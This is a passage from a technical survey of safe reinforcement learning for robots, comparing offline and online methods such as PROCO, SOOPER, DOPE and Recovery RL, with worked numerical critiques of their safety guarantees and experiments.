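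O3SRL chooses its penalty during training, but somebody still has to set the range. With a maximum penalty of 2 instead of 5, it exceeded the budget on five of the eight Bullet tasks, by a factor of 13 on DroneCircle. The bound above would predict this if the ideal penalty is higher than 2. With a maximum of 10, every task was within budget, but reward fell on most of them. Spacing the low penalties more closely also raised the DroneCircle reward, from 0.45 to the 0.65 in the table, with a budget of 40. The researchers' claim that their method doesn't need tuning for a particular budget is therefore too strong.

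Yang and colleagues tuned their settings by hand, trying, for example, batch sizes from 32 to 2,048 and hidden layers of 4 to 256 units. Their comparison shows what LexiSafe can achieve with good settings, but not how a team should choose those settings from a log.

As a precaution, Su and colleagues trained CDT with a stricter budget than the real one, but found that the trade-off between safety and reward became unstable.

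Fixing the settings before seeing the new task is more reliable. O3SRL used the same maximum penalty weight on all eight tasks in its main comparison, so its results are better evidence for a ninth task than eight separately tuned results would be. If the log is large enough, the team can also hold back some of it for a certified test, with a correction for the number of settings tried. Otherwise, the team has to choose the settings using a simulator or cautious trials on the real machine.

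### Data with few or no violations

As in the example of the robot and the wall, a log without violations doesn't show where the boundary lies. If $h$ has the same negative value at every recorded state, FISOR's recursion gives that value everywhere. Every state then counts as feasible, and training optimizes the policy only for reward.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks after removing all unsafe samples from the data. FISOR exceeded the cost limit on every task, and its average cost was 10.7 times the limit. Imitating the remaining data also failed on every task. One likely reason is that the data still contained infeasible states. Real logs can also lack unsafe samples if an operator stops the robot just before each collision.

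Xue and colleagues take the missing information from a written description of the constraint. Their method, PROCO, has four steps:

1. A large language model turns the description into a cost function, with instructions to label states near the danger as unsafe too.
2. The method checks this function against up to 100 known unsafe samples, all of which it must recognise. It also checks that the function doesn't label too many recorded safe states as unsafe. If either check fails, the language model tries again.
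3. Several neural networks learn the system's dynamics from the log. Starting from recorded states, the method simulates short runs with some random noise in the actions, and keeps the runs that end in a simulated violation.
4. An existing offline method learns from the recorded and simulated data which states are feasible, taking the worst prediction among the networks for simulated steps.

The wide definition of danger in the first step also makes the simulation more reliable, because the model's errors grow with each simulated step. A car that can't stop in time might take twenty steps to hit the obstacle. If the cost function counts the last few metres before the obstacle as unsafe, the simulation can detect the danger in fewer steps.

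PROCO works with different offline methods, and Xue and colleagues combined it with three:

| Method | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward without | Average reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The policies are much safer, but they also accomplish much less, and some may be safe mainly because they do very little. On one running task, the combination with CAPS had a cost and a reward of 0. The standard for "safe" is also looser than the paper's stated aim of zero violations. The researchers divided costs by 10 and accepted any result up to 1, so a policy with ten unsafe steps per episode would pass.

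PROCO still uses some violation data. Its second step used 100 unsafe samples per task, and safety was poor when the researchers skipped that step. Policies were also less safe with DeepSeek R1 as the language model than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. PROCO's advantage shrank as the researchers restored unsafe data. With the full dataset, adding PROCO to FISOR improved safety but reduced reward.

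Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, don't try to locate the boundary. They start from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that is random enough to explore but is assumed to stay within a safe set. The learner improves on it while paying a penalty for moving away from it. With a finite number of actions, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},$$

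where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. An action that $\pi_b$ never takes has probability zero, however high its estimated value. If every action that $\pi_b$ might take keeps the system in the safe set, the new policy stays there too.

The safe policy can come from a hand-built controller or from a log that contains only safe transitions. In the second case, a neural network learns to imitate the recorded actions, but it may give some probability to actions and states that the log does not contain. Lim and colleagues state that the resulting policy "does not strictly guarantee safety during rollouts". They use this policy only to restrict learning, and train on the logged data alone.

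Even a very small probability can greatly change the new policy. Suppose $\pi_b$ gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, their estimated values are 1, 2 and 10, and $\lambda = 1$. The third estimate is far too high, but the new policy never takes that action, and it takes the first two with probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54. If the imitating network instead gives the third action a probability of 0.001, the new policy takes it 84% of the time.

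## Starting online learning from an offline policy

An offline policy that is too cautious to perform well can still serve as a seed for online learning. If it stays within the cost budget, a learner can look for better behaviour on the real system and return control to the offline policy before the budget runs out. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) uses this idea. Its seed is a *prior policy* $\hat\pi$, which may come from logged data or an imperfect simulator.

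### Handing control back in time

The learner doesn't know the system's dynamics $f$, which determine the next state up to random noise. In episode $n$ it has a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$, both computed from the data so far. The *plausible models* are those that stay close enough to the prediction everywhere:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \{\tilde f : |\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a) \text{ for all } s, a\}$$

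Once the data have ruled out a model, it never returns. The first set, $\mathcal{F}_0$, represents what the team knows before going online.

Before each action, SOOPER estimates the cost that would follow if the learner took this action and the prior policy then took over. Ideally, this would be the highest cost under any plausible model. Searching through all the models is intractable, so the algorithm simulates only the predicted dynamics and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

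$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big]$$

If $\lambda$ is large enough, this *pessimistic cost-to-go* is at least as high as the worst case. At step $t$, the learner may take the proposed action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over and keeps control until the end of the episode.

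Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 10. If the discounted estimate of future cost is 12, the total is 22 and the learner may keep exploring. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the prior policy takes over.

The prior policy can still stay within the budget when the total is 26, because this estimate includes the proposed action, which the learner now won't take. The previous action passed the same test, which already accounted for the prior policy taking over in the next state. There is no previous test at the first step, so we must assume that the prior policy is safe there. The argument resembles the induction behind learning model predictive control, but it applies only to the expected cost.

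### Planning that ends at the fallback

The learner trains its own policy in episodes simulated with the learned model, where violations do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the real system would hand control to the prior policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from that point on.

Suppose one route earns 3 and then triggers the fallback, after which the prior policy would earn at least 6. This route is worth 9, ignoring discounting. A route that earns 11 without triggering the fallback is better, but one that earns only 8 is worse. The learner therefore gains from avoiding the fallback only when it can do better than the prior policy. The planning problem no longer has a separate cost constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

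When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs remained high on a pole-balancing task and a simulated race car. The learner had no signal that its plans would trigger the fallback, so it kept making such plans.

The planning reward also includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions. Earlier methods, such as Lyapunov-based learning, first collect data to enlarge the safe set and then look for high reward. SOOPER does both at once, which allows a bound on the reward lost during learning.

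SOOPER's safe set, which it never computes explicitly, consists of all policies that would pass the test at every step. The set grows as the model improves. In the example above, suppose the true future cost after the rejected action is 11 and the uncertainty penalty adds the other 5 in the estimate of 16. If new data reduce the penalty to 2, the total falls to 23 and the learner may take the same action.

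With unlimited data, the set grows to include every policy from which the prior policy could take over at any time without exceeding the budget. This is SOOPER's counterpart of the reachable safe set, and it depends on the seed. Suppose the best policy passes through a narrow gap where it would add a cost of 5, but the clumsier prior policy would add 18. With a cost of 10 so far, SOOPER would never enter the gap, however accurate its dynamics model, because the prior policy would exceed the budget there.

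### The two theorems

Both theorems require the true dynamics to be among the plausible models in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also rest on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Noise | Independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero, added to the next state |
| 2. Smoothness | Known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost |
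| 3. Complexity | A known RKHS norm bound for the dynamics, and a bounded kernel |
| 4. Safe prior policy | The prior policy meets the budget under every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true future cost from any state is no higher than the best safe policy's. Its actions include some normally distributed randomness |

The first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode. It requires the penalty

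$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel bound, $m$ is the number of state variables, $N$ is the number of episodes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This penalty can be huge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar C = 1$, four state variables, $\beta_N = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 5,940. Even if the model's uncertainty were only a thousandth of the noise at every step, the penalties would add up to 59, more than twice the budget of 25. The learner would then never get past the prior policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting. On the pole-balancing task, higher values made it more reliable that the policy met the constraint, and lower values gave better performance.

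The second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes, while the safety guarantee continues to hold:

$$\text{Reg}(N) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the most information that about $N \log N$ measurements could give about the dynamics. The average loss per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Very smooth kernels, such as the squared exponential, meet this condition, but rougher ones may not.

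The hidden constants are large too. One factor grows exponentially as the prior policy becomes less random, because the proof relies on the prior policy's random actions to collect data near the best policy's actions. For a vehicle with two controls that range from −1 to 1 and a prior policy whose actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, this factor is about 9 million, and the bound contains its square. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating how many episodes a real robot would need.

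Safety doesn't depend on the second part of Assumption 4, which compares future costs. If only that part fails, SOOPER still approaches the best policy in its reachable set, but a better safe policy may exist outside that set.

The first part is a stricter requirement than its wording suggests. The constraint is on the average cost over all starting states, but the proof assumes the prior policy is within budget from each one. Suppose the budget is 25, and the prior policy incurs a cost of 40 in the half of episodes that start in a cluttered area and 10 in the other half. Its average cost is exactly 25, which meets the constraint. SOOPER could still incur 40 in the cluttered area and almost 25 elsewhere, for an average of almost 32.5.

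### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested what happens if the prior policy comes from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. On five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, they trained each prior policy on altered dynamics, such as a different pole length, and then continued learning on the true ones. They recorded each method's highest cost at any point during training. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks, and on each task, no other method that stayed within budget clearly outperformed it.

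SOOPER also stayed within budget when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to its actions, which range from −1 to 1. These errors break the first assumption because they pass through the dynamics instead of being added directly to the next state. The prior policies were trained without such errors but were cautious enough to tolerate them.

The second test started from a log of 2 million transitions from PointGoal1, a task in which a robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The researchers trained the prior policy offline with MOPO, which learns a model from the log and penalises the policy where the model is uncertain. They combined MOPO with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight of a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The resulting policy met the safety constraint and performed reasonably well. SOOPER started from this policy, met the constraint during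 online learning and outperformed all the methods in the comparison.

The third test used a real remote-controlled car, which had to get around three tyres to reach a goal. The controller chose an action 60 times per second, and both steering and position measurements were delayed. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout. But the cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could still have touched the tyres gently without exceeding the budget.

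The researchers repeated the race car experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 logged transitions from the real car, and SOOPER again improved on it within budget. They had collected this log by running the policy from the simulator on the car, so they had a cautious controller before they had any data, which another team may not.

A further experiment separated the prior policy's two functions, as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. The researchers halved the size of the goal in PointGoal1, which made it harder to find. A learner that started from the prior policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its fallback met the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Learners that started from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, even when the prior policy was available as a fallback. An offline policy can therefore be useful as a starting point even where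 braking is a safe fallback.

All these results are averages, usually over 128 episodes, so they don't show how bad individual episodes were. The reported costs are also undiscounted, while the theorem bounds the discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

### An offline policy without a proof of safety

In the PointGoal1 experiment, the prior policy met the constraint when tested. Assumption 4 is stricter, because it requires the policy to stay within budget under every plausible model. Neither MOPO nor the primal-dual method guarantees this. MOPO's penalty makes the policy avoid places where the model's estimated uncertainty is high, but the model may also be wrong where that uncertainty is low. The primal-dual method pushes an estimate of the cost towards the budget, but the estimate may be too low.

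The fallback test has the same weakness. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and the networks may all make the same mistake. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the estimate of future cost is 12 but the true value is 18. The learner continues because the estimated total is only 22, although handing over to the fallback policy after the next action would bring the expected total to 28.

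Errors like this are most likely in states the prior policy would never have reached by itself, such as high speeds, because a cautious driver's log contains few examples of recovering from them.

A certified policy test on held-out runs could close part of this gap by bounding the prior policy's average cost from the usual starting states. It would not bound the cost after a handover in an unfamiliar state. The team would need data from such handovers to do that, perhaps from a simulator whose error is known.

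The team could also train the prior policy for a budget of 15 when the real budget is 25. This would leave a margin for errors in the policy's estimated cost from the usual starting states. The right margin depends on the size of those errors, which the log may not show.

### DOPE and small, countable problems

A team can meet the requirements more directly when the problem has finitely many states. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) assumes a known safe policy whose expected cost is known and below the budget. Unlike SOOPER's theorems, DOPE's need no Lipschitz constant or norm bound, because the algorithm counts how often each action leads to each state.

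DOPE keeps the reward bonus and cost surcharge from Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP algorithm. It also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data, which encourages more exploration. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it kept choosing the known safe policy for long stretches and learned very slowly.

With high probability, DOPE keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode, and its regret over $K$ episodes is

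$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\,S\sqrt{AK}\right)$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and a slack of $\Delta$ between the budget and the safe policy's cost. This is smaller than the bound for OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) reduces it by a further factor of $\sqrt{H}$ with an algorithm called DOPE+. In a test with three states and 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret.

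Logged transitions from the same system could add to DOPE's counts before the first online episode, but the log would have to be very large to help much. Suppose a problem has three states, two actions and 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, with $\delta = 0.05$. After 10,000 visits to a state-action pair at a given step, DOPE still adds at least 0.89 to the estimated cost to account for uncertain transitions, even though the true cost of a step can't exceed 1.

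### Switching on estimated risk

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) starts from recorded violations instead of a safe policy. The recordings may come from supervised demonstrations of what to avoid or from accidents during earlier tasks, and they don't have to show how to complete the task. Quessy and colleagues' learned safe sets require both recorded violations and runs that reach the goal.

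Recovery RL trains a network on these data to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation, $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$. It also trains a *recovery policy* to reduce this risk. During online learning, a separate task policy proposes each action. If the action's estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action with a low enough estimated risk, whereas SOOPER's prior policy keeps control until the end of the episode.

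The discount factor affects how early the recovery policy takes control. Suppose a collision is certain in 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.9. The estimated risk is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.2, the recovery policy takes control 15 steps before the collision, which is too late for a car that needs 18 steps to stop.

Recovery RL also has to keep the task policy from repeatedly proposing the same dangerous action. If the training data included only the recovery action, the task policy wouldn't learn that its own proposal had led to an intervention. Recovery RL therefore records the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action.

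Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They scored each method by how efficiently it traded violations for successes, so a method could make up for some violations with more successes. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the real robot. It protects the robot only if the risk estimate is correct and the recovery policy actually reduces the risk, and the training procedure guarantees neither.

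SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), also has a backup policy, but intervenes when a single action increases the expected future cost too much compared with using the backup immediately. Suppose the backup's expected future cost is 5 and the proposed action would raise it to 7. SAILR would intervene if its tolerance were 1. SOOPER would let the learner continue if its budget were 25 and little cost had built up so far. Like SOOPER, SAILR makes the problem unconstrained by ending the training episode at each intervention.

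SAILR's guarantee covers both training and the finished policy. It requires an intervention rule that meets certain conditions and a learner that finds a nearly optimal policy for the modified problem. A team that trains a neural network usually can't verify that the policy is nearly optimal. Wendl and colleagues add that SAILR guarantees good performance only at the end of training and only if interventions become rarer over time, and that it has no formal conditions to ensure they do.

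### A rule supplied from outside

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses offline data to speed up learning and enforces safety with a separate rule. The user supplies a function that marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. Like a safety filter, the system replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Training gradually moves from mostly offline data to an equal mixture of offline and online data.

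The theorem in the paper shows that repeated updates of the value function converge when the learner considers only permitted actions, but it doesn't show that those actions are safe. For example, a rule that ignored a car's speed could still permit a crash. The system also needs at least one permitted action in every state.

The main experiments used 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of online play for each. After subtracting the score of random play, the average score was 3.02 times the human level and 45% higher than that of earlier methods that combine offline and online data. These results are evidence that the method learns efficiently, but they provide little evidence about robots, because nobody has an exact list of safe actions for most machines.

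### Exploring with a fixed policy

All the methods above change the policy while it controls the real system. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose training an exploring policy entirely offline and keeping it fixed during deployment. The policy would do its normal task while collecting data near the edge of the region that the log or simulator covers well. Another round of offline training could then use the new data.

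The method needs a function $U(s)$ that is never smaller than the simulator's true error in state $s$. The user chooses a moderate level of uncertainty, $U_{\text{mid}}$, and the policy should explore the states where $U(s)$ equals this level. In two dimensions these states form a curve around each poorly known region, like a contour line on a map.

A reward for reaching the curve isn't enough, because the policy could stop at the first point and collect the same data repeatedly. Rewarding increases in uncertainty doesn't help either. Moving from an uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.5 would earn 0.3 by any route, and moving along the curve would then earn nothing. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore add two terms to the task reward:

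$$r' = \alpha(s)\,\langle \nabla U(s),\, s'-s\rangle + \beta(s)\,\langle W\,\nabla U(s),\, s'-s\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla U(s)$ points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. The weight $\alpha(s)$ is positive where uncertainty is below the target level and negative where it is above, so the first term moves the policy towards the curve from either side. In two dimensions, the matrix $W$ turns the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the curve. Its weight $\beta(s)$ is highest on the curve.

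The analysis shows that, in the long run, the policy balances its task reward against movement along the curve. The analysis doesn't bound the harm the policy may cause. In a simulated navigation task, the policy approached the uncertain region, moved around its edge and still headed for the goal. The researchers wrote the uncertainty function by hand for this test, so the result doesn't show how the method performs with an estimate learned from data.

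Uncertainty is also only a rough proxy for danger, because the simulator may be inaccurate in a harmless place and accurate at the edge of a cliff. A path of moderate uncertainty could lead over that cliff, and only the task reward would discourage the policy from following it.

One advantage of a fixed policy is that a team can test it thoroughly before deployment. But a simulator test is least reliable near the frontier, because the policy steers toward states where the simulator's error may be larger. A certified test on logged runs has a similar problem, because few of those runs explore there.
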